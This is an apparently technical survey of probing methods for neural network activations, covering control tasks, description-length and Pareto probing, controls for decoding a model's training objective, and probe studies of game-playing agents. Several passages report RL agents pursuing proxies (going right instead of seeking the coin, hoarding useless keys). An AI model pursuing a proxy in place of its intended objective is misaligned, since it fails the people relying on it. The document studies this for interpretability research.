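*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how easily a probe can score 100%. To study political censorship in nine language models, Frank wrote 24 prompts on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. He trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of each prompt and scored it on the same 48 prompts. It classified every prompt correctly in all nine models and at every layer he probed.

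He then trained three null probes, the same kind of classifier on distinctions unrelated to censorship: food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music, with eight prompts per topic. All three scored 100% at all 12 layers he probed in Qwen3-8B, as the political probe had. They also scored 100% at all 16 layers he probed in Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Perfect accuracy is therefore no better evidence that Qwen3-8B has a political-sensitivity detector than that it has a food detector.

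Frank also shuffled the political labels 200 times. From the third layer of Qwen3-8B onwards, the classifier fitted the shuffled labels perfectly too, as expected with 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions. This is stronger evidence than the null probes, which had only 16 examples each and were almost certain to fit perfectly. Null probes are more useful on held-out prompts, where, unlike shuffled labels, they can show whether the distinction of interest is easier to decode than an ordinary difference in subject matter.

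On held-out prompts, the shuffled labels gave about 50% accuracy and the real ones 73 to 100%, depending on the model. In a harder test, Frank trained the classifier on five sensitive topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8% and 100%. He chose the best layer after seeing these scores, which matters for some models. GLM-4 scored 94.8% at its best layer but averaged 78.8% over a range of layers fixed in advance. Each test also used only two to eight prompts. The results suggest that activations for different sensitive topics have something in common, but it could be a feature of the wording. A word-count baseline on the same splits would help rule that out.

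### Description length

Held-out accuracy and usable information both measure how well a trained probe performs, but not how hard it was to reach that performance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as well. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

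If the sender and receiver both have a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, the sender can transmit that label in about −log₂ *p* bits. A confident, correct prediction takes almost no bits, and a 50% guess takes 1 bit. The total over the data is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of a classifier's errors. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it must count too. Voita and Titov count them in two ways.

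The **variational code** includes the probe's weights in the message. Both sides agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a distribution β over the weights instead of one exact setting, and the length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of β from α, is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the second is the average number needed to encode the labels. Suppose the prior spreads one weight evenly over a range, and the probe works equally well with that weight anywhere in a particular eighth of the range. Specifying the weight then takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the weight has to be in a particular 1/1,024 of the range, specifying it takes 10 bits. Training minimises the total, so extra precision is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the weights.

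The **online code** avoids sending the weights. Both sides agree on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels without using a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat. If the blocks end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t_S* = *n*, the length is

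L_online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(*y*_{tᵢ+1 : tᵢ₊₁} | *x*_{tᵢ+1 : tᵢ₊₁})

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first *tᵢ* examples. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

#### An online code by hand

Suppose there are 16 pictures, two from each of eight mazes, each labeled by whether the coin is in the left or right half of the picture. The coin stays in the same place within a maze, on the left in four mazes and on the right in the other four. Network A has an activation that shows the coin's side, while Network B has activations that show only which maze the picture is from.

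The sender transmits one label at a time. To predict the next label, the probe counts how many earlier pictures with the same activations had each label, then gives each label a probability of (count for that label + 1) / (total count + 2).

With network A, the first picture with a coin on the left gives no earlier evidence, so the correct label has probability 1/2. For the second such picture the probability is 2/3, for the third 3/4, and for the eighth 8/9. Together these eight labels cost

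−log₂(1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 8/9) = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

The eight pictures with a coin on the right cost the same, so the total is 6.34 bits.

With network B, the probe has to learn the labels for each maze separately. The two labels from one maze take −log₂(1/2 × 2/3) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to send, so the eight mazes take 12.68 bits. Sending all the labels without a probe would take 16 bits.

Once trained on all 16 pictures, both probes are 100% accurate on further pictures of these mazes. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a network that represents the coin's side from network B, which only identifies the maze, but the description length is twice as long for network B. The difference would grow with more mazes, because network B's probe would have to memorise another fact for each one.

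#### Results on the control tasks

Voita and Titov revisited Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, in which the control task gives each word a fixed random tag. They used ELMo's activations and an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has low selectivity. The code lengths are in thousands of bits, for about 950,000 words.

| ELMo layer | Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
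|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| Embeddings | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| First | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| First | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| Second | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| Second | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet encoding the random tags requires over 60% more bits. On the first layer, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the variational code uses about 0.09 bits per word for the real tags and 0.49 for the random ones. The method used for the variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes to find a suitable one.

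Description length also depends less on the details of the probe than accuracy does. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings. Eight of them were more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the description length was always shorter for the real task. Changing only the random seed could change which of ELMo's two context layers gave more accurate tags, but the first layer always had the shorter description length.

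This doesn't settle whether the first layer holds more information about grammar, because the control task also has a shorter code there. Subtracting the real task's code length from the control task's, much as selectivity subtracts accuracies, gives a larger difference for the second layer (509, compared with 385 for the first, using the variational code).

A second set of experiments compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the embeddings. For parts of speech, the first layer's accuracy was 97.8% in the trained network and 95.7% in the random one, while the online codes were 192 and 294 thousand bits. The trained network had the shorter code in nearly every comparison across seven tasks. The exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the second layer's variational code was slightly longer in the trained network (56.8 against 54.3 thousand bits),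 although its online code was shorter (55 against 65). The two codes usually agree, but checking both is worthwhile when a result is close.

Description length can distinguish a network that stores parity in one activation from a wide random layer where a linear probe needs most of the possible inputs to learn parity. It cannot by itself show that training put the signal there. A yellow coin, for example, may also have a short code in the raw pixels, so researchers still need to measure code lengths for the input and the untrained network.

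### A curve instead of a single probe

Description length combines accuracy and complexity in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure them separately. They object that the variational code depends on the prior, which can be chosen to favour some probes over others. Instead, they train many probes of different complexity and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity.

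There are several ways to measure a probe's complexity. For a linear probe with weight matrix *W*, one measure is the rank of *W*, which is the number of independent directions in the activations that the probe uses. Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of *W*, which also depends on the size of the weights. Multiplying all the activations by ten allows the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, so comparing nuclear norms between networks requires activations on a similar scale.

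For MLPs, they measure how well the same design memorises labels shuffled example by example. They score this on the training data, where accuracy on the shuffled labels shows how much a probe can memorise.

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have accuracies of 90%, 93% and 92%, and can memorise 20%, 50% and 70% of shuffled labels, which measures their complexity. The 92% probe is not optimal, because the 93% probe is simpler and more accurate. The other two are optimal, and choosing between them depends on how much complexity one will accept for three more percentage points of accuracy. The optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the network's results. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues recommend publishing the curve as well as the area, because the area reduces the results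 to one number.

They argue against looking at either end of the curve alone. At the complex end, the best probe measures what the sentence contains, as the data processing inequality implies. At the simple end, a very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, which is easiest to read from a one-hot encoding, where each word has its own coordinate. This encoding is therefore often the best representation for tagging, even though it contains no information about context.

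The experiments covered five languages. When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot encodings and fastText embeddings beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data gave the right answer 86% of the time in English. A similar lookup for the grammatical relation between two given words was right 68% of the time.

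They then tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe must work out which word each word in the sentence depends on. These are the hypervolumes, with complexity measured by memorisation of shuffled labels:

| Language | One-hot | Random vector for each word | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
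| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads clearly in Basque, English and Finnish, and narrowly in Turkish. It is slightly behind fastText in Marathi. A harder task can thus reveal a difference that no probe would have found on an easy one. For the maze agent, this is another reason to probe for the walking distance to the coin instead of the coin's position.

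### When a linear and a nonlinear probe disagree

Suppose an MLP decodes the walking distance from the maze agent's activations and a linear probe does not. The agent may store the distance in a nonlinear form, or it may store only the walls and the coin, from which the MLP computes the distance. The researcher should report how well both probes do on the pixels and on an untrained agent's activations, with the same number of examples. If the MLP does as well on the pixels, its success is no evidence that the agent computed the distance. If it needs far fewer examples with the trained agent's activations than with the pixels or the untrained agent's, the trained agent probably computes at least part of what the MLP needs to find the distance.

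The number of examples also affects which probe scores higher. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probes language models for information about students' misconceptions. On a dataset of 565 examples, a two-layer MLP had a lower macro F1 than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024. On a dataset of 15,384 examples, the MLP scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets differ in other ways, but overfitting is a likely reason for the MLP's lower scores on the smaller one. Measuring accuracy at several training-set sizes would show whether an MLP's disadvantage disappears with more data, and the same measurements are enough to calculate an online code.

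An MLP probe can memorise so much that its results should be compared with a control task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trains a control probe on random labels, with each input keeping the same label across eight differently worded prompts. It counts an answer as decodable only if the answer is among the MLP's top ten predictions at least 10% of the time and the MLP beats the control probe by at least five percentage points. Without the second condition, the study would have wrongly classed the colours of objects as decodable in all six models it tested.

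Trying several sizes of probe is useful, but the results can be hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues decoded GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves in a maze with small transformers of one, two and four layers. They argue that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, larger decoders should consistently do better, and the four-layer decoder did not. But they had only 3,000 training examples, so the largest decoder may have overfitted. After the model had reasoned, going from one layer to two raised accuracy on the next move from 50.6% to 66.5%, as one would expect if the decoder were working out some of the moves itself. The one-layer decoder's 50.6% is safer evidence, because it is well above the 25% expected from guessing and a one-layer decoder is less able to plan.

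If the disagreement remains after these checks, the claim should name the probe. For example, a paper could report that, with 5,000 mazes, an MLP with 100 hidden units decodes walking distance better from the agent's activations than from pixels, but a linear probe does not. Others can test that result, whereas saying only that "the agent represents walking distance" omits the disagreement between the probes.

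## What is the right control for a probe of an objective?

If a model encodes its own objective, that objective should be easier to decode than objectives that played no part in its training, and easier to decode from that model than from models trained on something else. Suppose a probe decodes the walking distance to the coin from the maze agent's activations. If it decodes the distance to any other square equally well, the agent has a map of the maze in which the coin has no special place. If it decodes the distance to the coin equally well from an agent rewarded for reaching a key, then the reward for coins is not what made that distance decodable.

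### A reward that adds up word scores

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, provide a convenient example. They fine-tuned small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). If V(*w*) is the average rating of the word *w*, the reward for a text *s* is

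R(*s*) = clip(⅕ Σ V(*w*), −10, +10)

where the sum runs over the words in the text. A text whose only rated words are "loved" (2.9) and "great" (3.1) earns (2.9 + 3.1)/5 = 1.2. The clip matters only if the ratings add up to more than 50 in either direction.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on this reward. She runs it on 2,000 reviews of equal length, averages the activations over the words of each review, and trains a linear probe to predict the review's reward. On new reviews, the probe's R-squared is 0.80. At least six explanations for this result don't involve the model encoding its objective, and each needs its own control.

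| Rival explanation | Control | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised the labels | Structured control task | Permute the ratings among the words |
| The input already gives the answer | Input baseline | Train the probe on word counts |
| The architecture preserves the answer | Untrained network | Probe the same network with random weights |
| Pre-training taught the model the signal | Base model | Probe the model as it was before fine-tuning |
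| Any similar training would have taught it | Twin trained on another reward | Probe a copy fine-tuned on different word scores |
| The probe reads a correlated proxy | Cases where objective and proxy disagree | Test on phrases like "not good" |

### Permuting the lexicon

Because this reward depends only on which words a text contains, a researcher can make a control task by shuffling the ratings among the rated words, so that "great" might get the −1.3 that belongs to "boring". She keeps the new list fixed, recalculates every review's reward, and trains the probe again. This task has the randomness and structure that Hewitt and Liang require of a control task.

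Shuffling the ratings works best only among words of similar frequency. Otherwise a common word such as "like" could get a rare word's extreme rating instead of its modest 1.5 and dominate the new reward.

Even then, the permuted reward is harder to predict than the real one for a reason unrelated to training on the real one. Reviews that contain "loved" often contain "great" too, so a probe can predict much of the real reward from a review's overall tone, without information about each word's rating. The permuted reward has little to do with tone, so the probe needs information about the individual words. A probe of any model that represents tone will therefore be selective, whether or not the model was rewarded for sentiment.

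The input baseline is unusually strong here because, apart from the clip, the reward is a weighted sum of word counts. With enough labelled reviews, a linear probe on those counts would be almost perfect. A probe on the activations can do better only when labels are scarce, so the researcher should compare the two probes at several training-set sizes.

### The base model

Pre-trained models represent tone. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models that had received no sentiment reward. They found a direction for sentiment in GPT-2's first layer by clustering the activations of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two groups, without using their labels. When they used the most extreme activations along this direction to classify words in ordinary text as positive or negative, 78% of the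 classifications agreed with GPT-4's.

A probe for the VADER reward should therefore do fairly well before any fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues compared their probes with a regression with random weights, and report no probe of a base model. Two of their three sentiment models were Pythia models. Their training also penalised the model for departing from the base model's outputs, as is common in this kind of fine-tuning. The difference between the base and fine-tuned models may therefore be small, and detecting it could take many test reviews.

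Researchers can run the comparison in two ways. Training a new probe on each model shows whether fine-tuning made the reward easier to decode. Training a probe on the base model and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned model shows whether the signal still lies in the same direction. The results can differ, as in work by Nabi that *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites, where reinforcement learning left the accuracy of a retrained probe intact but rotated the direction it used. A drop in a fixed probe's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model lost the information.

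All the models should read the same texts. If each read its own writing, the fine-tuned model would see mostly positive reviews, so its probe would cover a different range of rewards from the other models' probes. Allchin probes game-playing agents on random play as well as their own play for a similar reason. An agent tends to stay in a few states, and a probe trained on its own play confounds that habit with how well the agent tracks the state of the game.

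### Twins trained on another reward

If the reward is easier to decode after fine-tuning, the cause may be fine-tuning in general rather than that particular reward. Models can even get better at a task when the reward contains no information about it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a checkpoint of the language model OLMo-2 7B on maths problems with randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, and the best run ended at 57.0%. Training that improves performance this much could plausibly also make task-related signals easier to decode.

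The right control is a copy of the same base model that gets the same amount of training on a different reward. It should also get the same prompts, because prompts can affect the result of training even when the rewards are random. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. A checkpoint that began at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run got above 23% without that instruction.

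For the sentiment model, the permuted lexicon can serve as the twin's reward. It has the same form and the same set of ratings as the real one. In the twin, it is no longer a control task, because the twin has had a chance to learn it. The researcher then probes both models for both rewards. These R-squared values are invented:

| | Probe for the real ratings | Probe for the permuted ratings |
|---|---|---|
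| Model trained on the real ratings | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Twin trained on the permuted ratings | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The real ratings are easier to decode in both models, so comparing 0.80 with 0.30 would exaggerate the effect of training. Write *s*(*m*, *r*) for the score of a probe for reward *r* on model *m*. With models A and B trained on rewards *a* and *b*, the relevant quantity is

D = [*s*(A, *a*) − *s*(A, *b*)] − [*s*(B, *a*) − *s*(B, *b*)]

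If one reward is easier to decode in both models, or one model has more readable activations overall, that advantage cancels out in D. Here D = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. If training on a reward raises its score by the same amount in each model, that amount is D/2, or 0.15. If the twin had scored 0.78 and 0.28, D would have been zero, and the scores would have given no evidence that training on the real reward made it easier to decode.

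One twin is not enough, because two training runs can differ by chance. The twin's reward also matters. Suppose it is the VADER reward with every sign reversed, so the twin learns to write hostile reviews. If weights *W* predict a reward, then −*W* predict its opposite equally well, so a retrained linear probe could score the same on both models. This probe can show that a model distinguishes praise from criticism, but not which one training rewarded.

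Recovering the sign requires a direction whose sign was fixed independently of the reward. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) constructs one in the language model Qwen3-8B, using written conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. The direction is computed from paragraphs written just after the player has worked out the rule. It is the average activations after the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule, minus the average activations before that point. The paper interprets this direction as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track.

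They then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a different word, such as "accordion", when choosing from a short list. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the preferred word's score rose about 25 times as much as the scores of the 49 words preferred by the other copies. They also trained ten more copies to avoid a word, and that word scored lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9% before training.

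This design rules out several rival explanations. The axis came from conversations unrelated to the word lists, so it could not have memorised which words were preferred. The comparison with the base model rules out pre-training as the explanation, and the other 49 words rule out a general effect of fine-tuning. But it is still unclear whether the axis responds to reward itself. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to imitate correct answers from maths and science benchmarks, without reward or preferences, and the axis rose on new questions from those benchmarks too. It may therefore respond to anything the model has learned to produce. A useful control would be a twin that learns by imitation to write "accordion" as often as the preference-trained copy does.

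### Which pattern supports which conclusion?

The sentiment example still needs cases where the reward disagrees with a proxy, and the obvious proxy is the meaning of the text. The reward ignores negation, so "the film was not good" earns 1.9/5 = 0.38 for "good", assuming that "not" has no rating. Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 takes negation into account. In 27 examples, they measured sentiment at the negated word, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the sentiment changed sign in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on how they found the sentiment direction. A probe that reads sentiment adjusted for negation will predict a negative reward for "not good", while one that reads the word ratings will predict a positive reward.

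The table gives invented R-squared values for five possible outcomes. The researcher trains her probes on 100,000 reviews in the first outcome and on 2,000 in the others.

| What she probes | Memorisation | Pre-training | Any fine-tuning | Proxy | Own objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, real reward | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned model, permuted ratings | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
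| Word counts, real reward | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Untrained network, real reward | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Base model, real reward | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Twin, real reward | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned model, reviews with many negations | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

With 100,000 reviews, the probe learns the rating of nearly every word, whatever ratings and network it is given, so the 0.97 is not evidence about the fine-tuned model. This probe also passes the negation test, because it has memorised that "good" is rated 1.9 and ignores the "not". Cases where the objective and proxy disagree are therefore informative only after the other controls have ruled out memorisation.

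With 2,000 reviews, the results for the permuted ratings, word counts and untrained network are the same in the remaining four columns, so a study that stopped after those controls would report the same success in all four. If the base model also scores 0.80, the signal was there before fine-tuning. If the base model scores 0.65 and the twin scores 0.80, fine-tuning made the reward easier to decode, but the choice of reward did not matter.

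In the "proxy" column, only the model trained on the real reward reaches 0.80, but its probe fails on negations. Training on the reward probably strengthened the model's representation of tone, which is related to the reward but distinct from it. Only the last column supports the claim that the model encodes the word ratings themselves. Even there, the researcher should run the base model and the twin on the negated reviews, in case they also score 0.75.

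### Selectivity cannot expose a proxy

CoinRun shows why a proxy needs its own test. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original game, in which the only reward comes from a coin at the far right of each level. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. They trained no probes, but if someone had used the original levels to train a probe for the agent's distance to the coin, it might have read the distance to the right-hand wall instead, because the two distances are the same in those levels.

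Selectivity can't show this, because the probe's score on the real labels is the same whichever name we give them, and the random labels involve neither the coin nor the wall. A probe that is 90% accurate on the real task and 20% accurate on the control task has a selectivity of 70 points whether we call it a coin probe or a wall probe. The same goes for every other control that uses only the original levels, including input baselines, untrained networks, description length and twins.

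The researcher can solve this by first applying the old probe, unchanged, to levels with the coin in random places. If its predictions still follow the wall, it was detecting the wall's position. She can then train a new probe on the new levels. If the new probe can predict the coin's position, the agent's activations do contain that information, although the old probe was not using it.

The new probe needs a baseline too, because the wall still says something about where the coin is. Suppose the distance *D* from the agent to the wall is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the coin is equally likely to be anywhere between the agent and the wall. The distance to the coin is then *C* = *UD*, where *U* is also uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of *D*. A linear probe that knows only *D* predicts *C* with an R-squared of

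Cov(*D*, *C*)² / (Var(*D*) Var(*C*)) = (1/24)² / (1/12 × 7/144) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

An R-squared of 0.43 for the coin's distance would therefore not be evidence that the agent represents the coin. Conditional probing, with the distance to the wall as the baseline, measures how much the activations add to the prediction of the coin's distance.

Behavioural tests need a similar correction, since an agent that ignores coins will run into some by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got it in 59.13% of test levels. The invisible-coin baseline got it in 55.50%, so the first agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

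Moving the coin in a few training levels may correct the agent's behavior but still leave too few examples to correct a probe. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents far more likely to seek it. With 100,000 training levels, that is about 2,000 exceptions. If a probe were trained on 5,000 examples from the same mixture, only about 100 would be exceptions, and a probe that ignored the coin would still be right on the other 98%. Researchers should report the score on the exceptions separately, because the overall score will hide errors on them.

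Some proxies differ from the objective only when the quantities in a level change. In another of their games, agents collect keys and earn a reward for each chest they open, and each chest uses up one key. The most an agent can earn is therefore the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the maximum always equalled the number of keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. A probe trained on the training levels to predict the achievable reward could likewise be tracking the number of keys. On a level with ten keys and five chests, it would then predict ten instead of five.

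A researcher can test only the proxies she thinks of. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so location could not serve as a proxy. When they gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Similarly, a coin probe that still works after the coin moves may be detecting the color yellow.

### Rewards with nothing to permute

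Many rewards apply to items that may never recur, such as an essay that a person rates or a robot's exact position. Giving each example its own random label would be no better than shuffling the labels.

Neuroscientists face this problem when they look for value signals in the brain. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined the claim that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode how much reward an animal expects from each action. These expectations change slowly as the animal learns. Firing rates also drift slowly for unrelated reasons, and two slow drifts often correlate by chance. The standard analysis classified 42% of simulated neurons with randomly drifting firing rates as value neurons. It did the same for 23% of auditory cortex neurons recorded from anaesthetised rats in an unrelated experiment.

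To solve this, they compared each neuron's activity with the values from other sessions. A real value neuron should follow the values from its own session more closely than those from sessions on other days. With this test, the share of neurons classified as value neurons in recordings from an earlier rat study fell from 32% to 3.6%. The same test would work for an AI agent's reward over long episodes, where both the activations and the reward may drift.

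This control can be too strict. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, pointed out that the better option in their experiments switched sides about every 40 trials. Values from different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together, or in opposition, so a real value neuron would also correlate with values from the wrong sessions. They also tried two other controls: simulating new sessions with a learning model fitted to each animal, and scrambling the timing of the neural activity while preserving its slow fluctuations. Value signals remained above chance in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum, and in some areas they did so even when compared with other sessions.

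Comparing sessions does not remove proxies either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing an action, in a learner that never calculated values. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as value neurons, because rewarded actions become more likely. The choice probabilities come from the same session as the values, so neurons that encode them can also pass a test that compares sessions.

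Another option is to invent rewards for the probe to predict. These should give similar states similar rewards, so that the probe can generalise from one to another. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024), which trains agents to pursue any reward on request, draws rewards of three kinds: a single random goal state, a random linear function of the state, and a small neural network with random weights. The single goal gives the most abrupt reward and the linear function the smoothest, with the networks in between.

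Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, describes rewards whose smoothness and sparsity can be adjusted. For smooth rewards, the probability of drawing a reward function *r* is proportional to

exp(−½ {E[(*r*(*sₜ*) − *r*(*sₜ₊₁*))²] + α E[*r*(*s*)²]})

where *sₜ* and *sₜ₊₁* are consecutive states in recorded data. The first term makes rewards that jump between neighbouring states unlikely, and a smaller α makes smoothness matter more relative to size. For sparse rewards, Ollivier picks *k* random states and gives each a random weight. With *k* = 1 there is one goal, and with suitable scaling a very large *k* approaches an independent random reward for every state.

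Neither paper is about probing, but the same rewards can serve as controls if they match the real one. The maze agent's reward is a single square, so the natural controls are other single squares, at similar distances from the start. For a reward that varies continuously, the researcher can measure its roughness as

E[(*r*(*sₜ*) − *r*(*sₜ₊₁*))²] / (2 Var(*r*))

Roughness is 0 if the reward never changes from one step to the next, and about 1 if consecutive rewards are unrelated. If the real reward has a roughness of 0.1, the control rewards should too. An independent random reward for every state would be far harder to decode, so almost any real reward would look unusually easy to decode by comparison.

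Essays have no neighbouring states, so the researcher could instead use a separate network to turn each essay into a vector, and use a random function of that vector as a reward. To match the difficulty of the real reward, she could keep only the random rewards that word counts predict about as well as they predict the real one. She should also discard any that correlate strongly with the real reward, or she will repeat the problem that Shin and colleagues found with sessions. With 19 matched rewards, the significance test described earlier for random networks can give a *p*-value as low as 1/20. Decoding them from one model takes only 19 more probes, but training a twin on each would take 19 more fine-tuning runs.

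## What have such probes found in game-playing agents and small transformers?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Researchers have trained an agent on each game and used linear probes on its activations to predict what it would do next. As an input baseline, they used linear probes on the raw observation. The activation probes easily beat this baseline in Sokoban but did not beat it in Craftax. However, the baselines and labels differed so much between the two games that the agents may be more alike than these results suggest.

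Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the Sokoban agent. The Craftax experiment was smaller and preliminary. In a third study, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, searched small transformers for an optimisation algorithm that they might have learned in training. These are the controls that each study reported:

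| Control | Sokoban agent | Craftax agent | Small transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | No | No | No |
| Input baseline | Yes, mostly on patches of the board | Yes | No |
| Untrained network | No, but partly trained checkpoints | No | Stages of training, for some probes |
| Similar model trained on something else | No | No | Yes |
| Intervention along the probe's directions | Yes, and it worked | Yes, and it failed | No |

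### Where a Sokoban agent will push its boxes

The Sokoban levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for covering all four targets. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

Bush and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It has three layers, and each updates its memory three times before every move. Each layer's memory is 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure, but it learned to solve 97.3% of unseen levels.

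The probes looked for two concepts, each defined for every square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction of the next push that moves a box off the square. Each has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did. They depend on the training objective, since an agent with a different reward would push the boxes elsewhere, but they describe the agent's future behaviour rather than its reward.

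A 1x1 probe takes the 32 numbers for one square and scores five labels, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, and it uses the same weights for every square. A 3x3 probe also takes the numbers for the eight surrounding squares and has 9 × 160 = 1,440 weights. The training data covered 106,600 moves, or about 6.8 million labelled squares, and the probes were tested on new levels. A linear probe with 160 weights cannot memorise much of the training data, so the lack of a control task matters little here.

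Most squares have the label "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, on which always answering "never" would earn less than 0.2. Averaging the published F1 scores over the five labels gives these results:

| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
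| Box push direction, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1x1 baseline is very weak. Its only input is the state of one square, and there are just seven possible states, such as wall, box or empty target. For both concepts, it never predicted "up", "down" or "left", and its "right" predictions were correct 27.07% of the time. The identical figures suggest that the baselines for both concepts predict "right" whenever the square contains a box. The agent can enter such a square only by pushing the box ahead of it, so the two concepts then have the same label.

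The activations for one square, by contrast, can contain information about the whole board, because every update mixes each square with its neighbours and adds a summary of the full grid. An untrained copy of the network would do the same mixing, so it would be a fairer comparison than a single square of the observation. Bush and colleagues did not report this comparison, but several of their other results make it unlikely that mixing alone explains the scores.

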